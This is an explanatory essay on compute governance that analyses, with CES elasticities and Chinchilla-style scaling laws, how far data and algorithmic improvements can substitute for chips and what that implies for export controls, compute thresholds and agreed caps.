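# How far data and algorithms can substitute for computing power in AI, and what that means for compute governance

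## The three inputs, the measure of substitution, and why governments control chips

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the computing power that developers need to build and run it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the United States and the European Union have written rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Such policies assume that a developer without enough chips cannot build the same system some other way. But AI models also depend on data and algorithms, and developers keep getting better at using both. What chip controls can achieve, and for how long, depends on how far data and algorithms can make up for missing chips.

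Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, follow Ben Buchanan in calling data, algorithms and computing power the "AI triad". They treat skilled people as a secondary input, since people produce and combine the other three.

### The inputs in one training run

In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro, a large language model, which is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

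Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the rule to models that use every parameter for every token. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion parameters for any one token, and for models of this type *NITP* (2026) counts only the parameters in use. The estimate for V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens is therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

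DeepSeek's earlier model V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that the run took 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At the same pace, that cluster would need more than five months to train V4-Pro.

The figure of 9.7 × 10^24 covers only the main training run. It leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. It also leaves out experimental compute, which researchers use for trials before a final run, and the computing power needed to serve users afterwards. A developer short of chips has to ration all of these.

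The quantity and quality of data relate to compute differently. Training V4-Pro on each extra token takes roughly another 300 billion operations, so a developer with too few chips would have to shrink the model to train it on more text. Better text doesn't increase the computing power needed for the final run, though finding it takes work and sometimes additional computing power. DeepSeek filtered out web pages that software had generated in batches or from templates, and prioritized long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports.

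Algorithms are the model's architecture, the rule that adjusts its parameters (the optimiser), and the techniques that keep training stable. V4-Pro's architecture is a "mixture of experts", in which a routing step in each layer sends each token to 6 of 384 groups of parameters, plus one group that always runs. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters every time would need about 33 times as many operations per token. DeepSeek also switched to an optimiser called Muon, which it credits with faster learning, and found ways to suppress sudden jumps in error that had disrupted training.

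V4-Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model from the same series, gives a first hint of how far better software can make up for less compute. It has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its main run took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3's. Yet before post-training it beats V3.2, an updated model of V3's size, on most of the benchmarks in *DeepSeek-V4*. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, V4-Flash scores 68.3 and V3.2 scores 65.5. DeepSeek credits architecture, data quality and training methods jointly, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

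Comparing V4-Flash with V4-Pro comes closer to isolating the effect of compute, because DeepSeek trained both with nearly the same methods and quantity of data but used about four times as much compute for V4-Pro. On MMLU, an older exam on which most strong models now score near the top, V4-Pro scored only slightly higher, at 90.1 against 88.7. On Simple-QA Verified, which tests recall of facts, V4-Pro scored 55.2 and V4-Flash 30.1. The effect of a compute shortage therefore depends a good deal on the task.

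### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. In a competitive market, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by one percent. If chips became more expensive relative to researchers and AI companies responded by shifting heavily towards researchers, σ would be high.

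The standard formula for working with this number is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which assumes that σ is the same at every level of production:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, K is compute, L is the other input, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use the formula with K as the compute that AI companies devote to research and L as their researchers' labour. In principle, L can be anything that might substitute for compute.

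Suppose the two inputs have equal weight (a = 0.5) and units are chosen so that an actor starts with K = 1, L = 1 and therefore Y = 1. An embargo cuts the actor's compute to a tenth of its starting level. How much more of the other input does the actor need to return to Y = 1?

With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and the condition for restoring output is 0.5√0.1 + 0.5√L = 1. This gives L ≈ 2.8, so the actor needs about 2.8 times as much of the other input. With σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5, and the actor needs ten times as much. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 2/(1/K + 1/L). When K is 0.1, this becomes 2/(10 + 1/L), which never exceeds 0.2 however large L becomes. Output is 18 percent of its original level if the actor leaves the other input unchanged, and increasing that input a millionfold raises it only to 20 percent.

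| σ | Output after the cut, other input unchanged | Other input needed to restore output | Highest output attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% of the old level | 2.8 times | no limit |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 28% | about 81 times | 3.2 times the old level |
| 0.5 | 18% | no amount suffices | 20% of the old level |

Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. An actor can sometimes make up for a shortage of one complement with more of the other, depending on the size of the cut as well as on σ. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, an actor that lost a fifth of its compute could recover with a third more of the other input. If its compute were cut to a tenth, it could still recover at σ = 0.83, but only with an enormous increase in the other input. Below a σ of about 0.77, recovery from that cut becomes impossible.

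Estimates from other industries fall on both sides of that line. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, the actor in the example could never recover more than about half its old output. Forethought gives reasons to be cautious about applying such estimates to AI. They often come from settings in which the ratio of the inputs varied by a factor of about two, and nobody has tested whether the formula holds when the ratio changes by a factor of ten or a thousand. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because producers eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. If the same is true of AI, a cut in compute should hurt most at first and less as the actor reorganises around it.

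### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Algorithms and data quality are hard to include in a formula like this because neither comes in units. Researchers therefore measure improvements in both by the equivalent amount of compute.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out how to measure improvements that developers make after the main training run. Researchers measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, add the improvement, and measure again. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the better score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If the improved model does as well as an ordinary model with five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

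The same improvement can produce different gains on different tests. For example, Davidson and colleagues estimated that extra training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific and technical text gave a gain of about 5 on general science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. More training compute tends to help with all kinds of tasks, whereas many improvements help with only one kind, so a large gain on a single benchmark can make a substitute for chips look better than it is.

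The gain may also depend on how much compute a developer already has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, all developers benefit in equal proportion. If f rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a method that cuts the compute a leading company needs by a factor of 20 might cut it by a factor of only 3 for a developer with a hundredth of the company's chips.

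Multiplying training compute by the gain yields effective compute. A run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP with methods that have a gain of 4 counts as 10^25 effective FLOP. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI uses the related term software progress for the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether the saving comes from algorithms or from data. The same essay identifies distillation as a weak spot in these concepts. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This can cut the second model's training compute dramatically, but it relies on an earlier training run by the same developer or another. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to draw on, so the saving does not translate into new capabilities there in the way that "effective compute" suggests.

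Writing effective compute as a product also assumes an answer to the substitution question. If only the product counts, software that is ten times better exactly offsets a tenfold cut in chips, and there is no limit to how far software can replace chips. This is the σ = 1 case, and it holds only if the software gain is the same at every scale and the developer can obtain the better software.

Better algorithms come from research, and research needs chips too. Whitfill and Wu model the improvement of algorithms as the result of two inputs, research compute and labour, joined by a CES function. They see a case both for and against labour substituting for compute. More or better researchers might design experiments more carefully, or learn from small trials what others learn from large ones. On the other hand, ideas eventually need testing, and the tests may have to be big. If the second view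 is right, a chip shortage both shrinks the final training run and delays the algorithms that were supposed to compensate for this.

### Why compute became the handle

The policy case for controlling chips is that compute matters and can be controlled. Sastry and colleagues note that the training compute of notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, mostly because developers bought more chips, and companies would hardly have spent so much without a return. They also give four reasons why compute is unusually easy to control.

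Large amounts of computing power are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking and cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power supply. However, a state could put a data centre underground, and satellite images do not show what the machines are computing.

Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip in use for one job is unavailable for another. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict, because anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost. The American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

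Compute is much easier to measure than a research team's talent, because officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory.

Finally, only a few companies make the most advanced chips. In early 2024, when Sastry and colleagues published, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of them, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produced. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. A government with influence over a handful of firms could therefore influence the whole supply.

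Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and rate neither data nor algorithms high on any of them. They rate a finished model low on detectability, which matters because people can run a leaked or published model without the chips used to train it.

These are good reasons to think that a government can control chips, but whether it thereby controls capabilities depends on σ. The paper itself lists algorithmic progress, and narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute, among the limits of the approach.

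Governments have three main tools. Export controls deny particular countries chips or the machines for making them, as the American rules do to China. A compute threshold imposes legal duties on any model or developer that exceeds a certain amount of training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations, about ten times the compute used to train V4-Pro. Under an agreed cap, states or companies would promise one another to stay below some level of compute, backed by inspections or limits built into the hardware.

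### Three aims that substitution affects differently

Supporters of these instruments have different goals for them. Suppose someone publishes a method that halves the compute needed for every model. The gap between a leader and a follower stays roughly the same, because both can use the method, but more people can reach any particular capability, and AI as a whole advances faster. Whether the method has undermined chip controls depends on whether they were meant to preserve that gap, limit who can reach a capability, or slow AI down.

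Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name two of the effects. The access effect is the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. The performance effect is the rise in the performance a fixed budget can achieve. They attribute both effects to cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

**Keeping a lead.** A government may want its own companies to stay ahead of a rival's. The performance effect helps, because those with the most compute still come out on top if everyone has equal access to improvements. Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to grow if large developers keep their discoveries secret or raise their spending faster than others. The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling, as in the recognition of handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s.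 Distillation also makes a lead harder to keep, since a follower can learn from the leader's model and the leader has nothing comparable to learn from. Keeping a lead therefore depends on whether the substitutes available to the follower help it more than they help the leader. One indicator is the capability lag, the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same level of capability.

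One aim of controlling chips is to keep a specific dangerous capability, such as designing a biological weapon, out of reach. For this aim, it doesn't matter how far ahead the leader is. The access effect steadily erodes this control. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

How long a control delays a restricted actor depends on how much less compute the actor has than a capability requires, and on how fast that requirement falls. Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today and the actor has 10^24. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the actor can reach the capability in about two years; if it falls tenfold a year, the wait is one year. A much harsher control that held the actor to 10^23 would only double the wait. If a developer publishes a capable model's parameters,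 the delay ends at once. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments and large developers should use the delay to build defences, though they add that even then attackers may keep the advantage in some fields, including biotechnology.

Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy, and an agreed cap on compute is the obvious way to slow everyone. Substitution would have to work differently under such a cap than under export controls. A follower under export controls can read the leader's papers, copy its methods and train on its outputs. This produces catch-up progress, a fall in the compute needed to reach what someone else has already reached. When a cap binds the leaders too, nobody is further ahead to copy, and new savings have to come from research that is itself short of chips if the cap covers experiments. The cap's effect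 would therefore depend on how fast software went on improving if compute stopped growing everywhere.

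## What scaling laws imply about trading data against compute

Researchers have trained hundreds of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find out how much each affects performance. The formulas they fit to the results, known as scaling laws, are the closest thing AI has to a measured production function. At least for the main training run, researchers can use them to calculate how much extra text could make up for missing chips.

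### The Chinchilla formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and a lower loss means better prediction.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data or compute. They advised training very large models on relatively little text. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

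Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must halve the number of parameters to double the number of tokens.

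Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

Later work attributed most of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to differences in method. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced it to their small models and to a parameter count that left out the parameters that store the vocabulary. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) nearly reproduced the older law by copying its training set-up, including a warm-up phase that was too long for small models.

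The Chinchilla formula had a problem of its own. Its published numbers implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 and their other two methods supported 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made matters worse. The two versions are:

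Original: L = 1.693 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285

Refit: L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Its exponents have standard errors of about 0.02, but A and B are much less certain.

The refitted formula shows that Gopher was trained on too little text. Its reducible loss is 0.182, of which 0.050 is due to the model's size and 0.132 to the shortage of text. Chinchilla's is 0.157, split almost evenly between the two. A developer using Chinchilla's ratio of text to model size could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, so more text did substitute for compute in this case.

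### Model size and data are complements

The elasticity of substitution between model size N and training tokens D follows from the formula. Making the model one percent larger lowers the loss by about a/100, where a = αA/N^α, and adding one percent more tokens lowers it by about b/100, where b = βB/D^β. Both steps use the same amount of extra compute, so a equals b at the compute-optimal point.

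Now hold the loss constant. If the model grows by one percent, the developer can use a/b percent fewer tokens, and the ratio N/D rises by 1 + a/b percent. Meanwhile each extra parameter replaces fewer and fewer tokens. The number it replaces is aD/(bN), which falls by (1 + α) + (1 + β)a/b percent. Dividing the change in the ratio by the change in this exchange rate gives the elasticity:

σ = (a + b) / [(1 + α)b + (1 + β)a]

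At the compute-optimal point, the elasticity of substitution between model size and data is 2/(2 + α + β), which is 0.74 with the refitted exponents. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, derive the same formula and get about 0.76 from the original exponents. Both values are below 1, so model size and data are complements.

However, any positive α and β put σ below 1, so the form of the equation guarantees this result before anyone fits it to data. The evidence for the result is therefore how well the equation describes real training runs. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) provides a check that doesn't assume the equation. It estimates directly from training runs how the benefit of a larger model changes with the amount of text, and finds that the benefit grows as text increases, which also suggests that model size and text are complements.

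### Why more text cannot replace chips in training

Training on each extra token takes compute, so an actor short of chips could train on far more text only by shrinking its model. The formula gives the amount of performance lost by using a smaller model.

Suppose α = β = 0.35, close to the refit, and each of the two reducible terms equals 1 at the compute-optimal point, in suitable units, for a reducible loss of 2. With ten times as many tokens, the data term falls to 10^−0.35, or about 0.45. The size term can then rise to 1.55 without changing the loss, so the model can be smaller by a factor of 1.55^(1/0.35), or about 3.5. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so it rises by a factor of 10/3.5, or about 2.8.

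| Tokens, relative to the optimum | Model size for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 57 | 11 |
| below 0.14 | no size is enough | no amount is enough |

The optimal mix of model size and training data reaches a given loss with the least compute, so any other mix needs more. Halving or doubling the number of training tokens raises the compute needed by only 15 to 25 percent, but the penalty grows quickly with larger changes. A developer with less than about 14 percent of the optimal amount of text can't reach the same loss even with an infinitely large model, because the data term alone exceeds the total that loss allows.

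Suppose instead that an embargo cuts the actor's compute to a tenth. Its best option is to shrink both the model and the data by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Each reducible term, and therefore the reducible loss, then rises by a factor of 10^0.175, or about 1.5. For a model like Chinchilla, this would raise the total loss from 1.97 to about 2.05. An unlimited supply of ordinary text would not help, because the actor has already split its compute between model size and data in the best way.

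However, extra training text can reduce the number of chips needed to run a model, because it lets a smaller model reach the same loss. For this reason, developers now routinely train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. With the exponents above, that takes about five times the minimum training compute needed to reach the same loss, but the model is about a quarter of the size of the compute-optimal one.

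Whether this trade saves computing power overall depends on how much the model is used. If running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, the smaller model in the tenfold case uses less computing power in total once it has processed roughly eight times as many tokens for users as the compute-optimal training run would have needed. A company with many users and few chips may well want to make this trade, but it still needs enough chips for the longer training run.

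Because data and compute are complements, extra chips also do less for a developer that has plenty of them but is running out of text. Hao and Merrill make the simplifying assumption that model size and data are useful only in fixed proportion, so enlarging a model without adding data gains nothing. In their analysis, when computing gets cheaper, a profit-maximising company with a fixed stock of text spends less on training rather than building a larger model. If the leading developers ran out of useful text, their lead in chips would help them less in pre-training.

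### How much the exponents vary

Researchers have revised the exponents several times since 2024, and the trade-off changes with them.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper were ambiguous, with differences of up to 15 percent. Which count they used made no meaningful difference to the exponents or to the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. But when they deliberately added or subtracted a constant from every model's parameter count, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. With the refitted β, that range would put σ between 0.78 and 0.70.

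The type of text also matters. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted a scaling law to 117 models trained on program code and got an α of 0.485 and a β of 0.298. The unit of data is partly arbitrary too, since developers can cut text into longer or shorter tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best model size grows in proportion to the number of bytes of text, so the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter holds only for tokens of a certain length.

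Lower exponents make substitution easier. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated an α of 0.25 and a β of 0.21 for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Videau and colleagues question the form of the equation. They fitted it to 404 runs from an earlier project, Farseer, and to 134 runs of their own. The errors were largest where model size and data were most out of balance, which are the cases that matter for trading one against the other. They therefore raise the sum of the two reducible terms to a power k, which came out between 0.31 and 0.45 on these two collections. On the largest of their own runs, which they had held back from the fitting, the average error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the new version was about as accurate as the old one.

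The power k changes how fast the loss falls but not which combinations of N and D give the same loss, so the formula for σ still applies with the new exponents. The last three columns below follow from each pair of exponents, as in the worked example.

| Fit | α | β | σ | Compute for the same loss with 10 times the data | Least data, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 2.6 times | 12% |
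| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 2.9 times | 14% |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 3.0 times | 20% |
| Merrill and colleagues, Olmo 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 2.2 times | 5% |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 2.9 times | 13% |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 4.2 times | 37% |

Across the six fits, the penalty for using ten times the data varies by a factor of about two, and the minimum amount of data varies by a factor of seven. In all six, a developer past the optimum can't save training compute by adding text.

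### The assumption inside effective compute

Suppose instead that a developer improves its text, filtering it so well that each token is worth ten unfiltered ones. In the formula, D becomes 10D. The developer can then train a model of the original size to the original loss with a tenth of the tokens, and so a tenth of the compute. This compute-equivalent gain of 10 exactly offsets a tenfold cut in chips. Experiments would have to show whether filtering can achieve anything close to this.

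Effective compute extends this reasoning to every improvement in software, and so assumes that σ = 1. Anyone who writes the efficiency gain, m, as a single number makes this assumption, whether or not training runs support it.

Now let the gain depend on the compute a developer actually uses:

m(C) = kC^γ, so that effective compute = kC^(1+γ)

This reduces to the usual product when γ is zero, and the improvement is scale-dependent when γ is positive. The method imagined earlier, worth a factor of 20 to a leading company but only 3 to a follower with a hundredth of the chips, has a γ of about 0.41. When both developers use it, the gap between them grows from 100-fold in chips to about 670-fold in effective compute. At that γ, a developer that lost nine tenths of its chips would need k to rise about 26-fold to recover, compared with tenfold under the simple product.

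If γ stays fixed, better software can make up for any cut in chips, but at a worse rate. If new methods keep raising γ, each advance helps most where chips are plentiful, and software and chips become more like complements. A negative γ would favour the follower.

The scaling laws show where such a γ could come from. At the best split between model size and data, the reducible loss is proportional to C^−s, where s = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.178 in the refit. An improvement that only lowers A or B is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. An improvement that raises s makes the curve steeper. Raising s to 0.20, for example, gives a γ of about 0.12, so a developer with a hundred times its rival's compute would get a gain about 1.75 times as large.

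Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's is a scale-dependent improvement, although it needed no new architecture. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform about equally well at the small scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, and that the gap between them widens as compute grows. The gain from switching stays below tenfold over much of the compute range developers use today. Gundlach and colleagues also found scale-dependent gains in training experiments, so the simple product can't be right for every improvement.

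### Where the formulas stop being reliable

A scaling law is most reliable within the range of the training runs used to fit it, but policy questions usually concern larger runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula by the standard method to four published collections of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. They then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each collection, the fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of the difference arose because the standard method optimised poorly, but in a synthetic example the estimates from two nearly perfect fits still differed by a factor of 75.

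The formula also extrapolated poorly in a test on real models. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted it to 81 small runs from Delphi, an open series of models trained with one recipe, and used it to predict the loss of seven larger models, the largest of which used 333 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.149 nats, almost as large as Chinchilla's entire reducible loss in the refit. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by only 0.018 nats, so careful extrapolation can work when the recipe stays the same.

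Predictions for unusual ratios of data to model size need particular care. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs that all had the same ratio. On runs with other ratios, the fitted formula explained 78 percent of the variation in loss on average. The estimates in the top and bottom rows of the worked example are therefore rougher than those in the middle rows.

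Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a different kind of layer and trained the new version in nearly the same way. It matched the old model's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49 percent fewer. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 1.5 when measured by loss and 2 when measured by MMLU. At the end of pre-training, the new model was better at mathematics and slightly worse at coding, differences that a single loss figure would not show.

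*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested a two-step method for predicting the Delphi models' benchmark scores from compute. A scaling law estimated how well a model would predict the text of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and an S-shaped curve converted that estimate into a score. The curve fitted well, but the scaling law became inaccurate when it was used to predict many larger models from a few small ones, which made the predicted scores inaccurate too. On an S-shaped curve, the 1.5-fold rise in reducible loss from a tenfold cut in chips could eliminate most of a model's score on one test and barely change its score on another.

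Finally, the Chinchilla formula covers only pre-training, on text the model hasn't seen before. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model on less than one full pass through their data, so their fit can't show how much repeated text helps. The formula also has no term for post-training, where a developer may use compute to have the model work through practice problems, or train it on another model's answers.

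## Training experiments on algorithms: gains that shrink when compute is scarce

Researchers can measure an algorithm's compute-equivalent gain by training models with and without it. Multiplying the gains from every important invention should give the total progress in software, which Ho and colleagues estimate at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried this with small models and could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They attribute most of the shortfall to a few inventions that save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

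### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most of the savings in compute were small. A newer way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula that sets how strongly each unit responds, cut it by a factor of 1.17. Rescaling signals at the beginning of each block instead of the end cut it by a factor of 1.87. Using the AdamW optimiser instead of the older stochastic gradient descent cut it by a factor of 1.67. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent.

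The savings from separate improvements also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reverting four components of the modern Transformer at once. Multiplying the gains measured separately predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From the pre-2017 type of network to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. These measured gains come from fitted curves. Individual training curves give 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9. With either method, an actor that combines published improvements to make up for missing chips will probably gain less than the product of the published gains.

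### A gap that widens with compute

The pre-2017 network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute, C. The remaining, reducible loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer, C^−0.089 for the Retro Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

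The 2017 Transformer and the modern one benefit almost equally from extra compute, so the refinements since 2017 help about as much at every scale tested. The LSTM benefits less and falls further behind as compute grows. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from an LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain, and switching to Chinchilla's rule multiplies that by 3.7. All other changes contribute a further factor of 2.6, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models that the team took from other papers. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. Because the factors multiply, the team compares their logarithms. The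 first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the gain measured this way.

The factor of 3.7 comes from the original Chinchilla formula. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the formula's constants, which lowers the factor to about 2.4. This barely changes the total, most of which comes from the switch to Transformers.

### What an actor without chips misses

For the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, γ in the formula m(C) = kC^γ is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. This is close to the γ of the hypothetical method that gives a leading company a 20-fold gain and a follower a 3-fold gain.

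Suppose a follower has a hundredth of the leader's compute and both use LSTMs. According to the fitted curves, the follower's reducible loss is 36 percent higher than the leader's. If both switch to Transformers, both models improve, but the leader's improves more, and the follower's reducible loss is then 53 percent higher. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each model, the leader's gain is six times the follower's, so the gap in effective compute grows from 100-fold to 600-fold.

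For the same reason, an embargo that takes nine tenths of a Transformer developer's compute cuts its LSTM-equivalent compute about 24-fold.

The difference is largest over long periods. The team estimates that between 2012 and 2023, algorithms would have improved perhaps 20-fold for a developer that always trained with only 10^16 FLOP, and 3,360-fold for one whose compute grew with the trend. The 20-fold gain is smaller than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years.

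If a government wants to keep a particular capability out of reach, the relevant compute saving is the one at that level of performance. The switch to Transformers cut the compute needed to reach the easier loss level 7.9-fold and the harder one 29-fold, so it lowered the barrier more for the harder target. Once everyone has made this one-time switch, leaders can keep improving by adding chips, while an actor with a fixed supply has to wait for another invention.

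A chip shortage may also make scale-dependent methods harder to find. These methods can look unremarkable or even harmful in a small experiment, so a laboratory without enough compute for large trials may discard them.

### Fast progress against one baseline, none against another

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example of how scale-dependence can mislead. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers adopt it in 2018 and afterwards only train bigger models, anyone who measures efficiency against the LSTM will record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, although the algorithms haven't changed.

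Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but the same models have a constant twofold efficiency advantage over ordinary Transformers, so their rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

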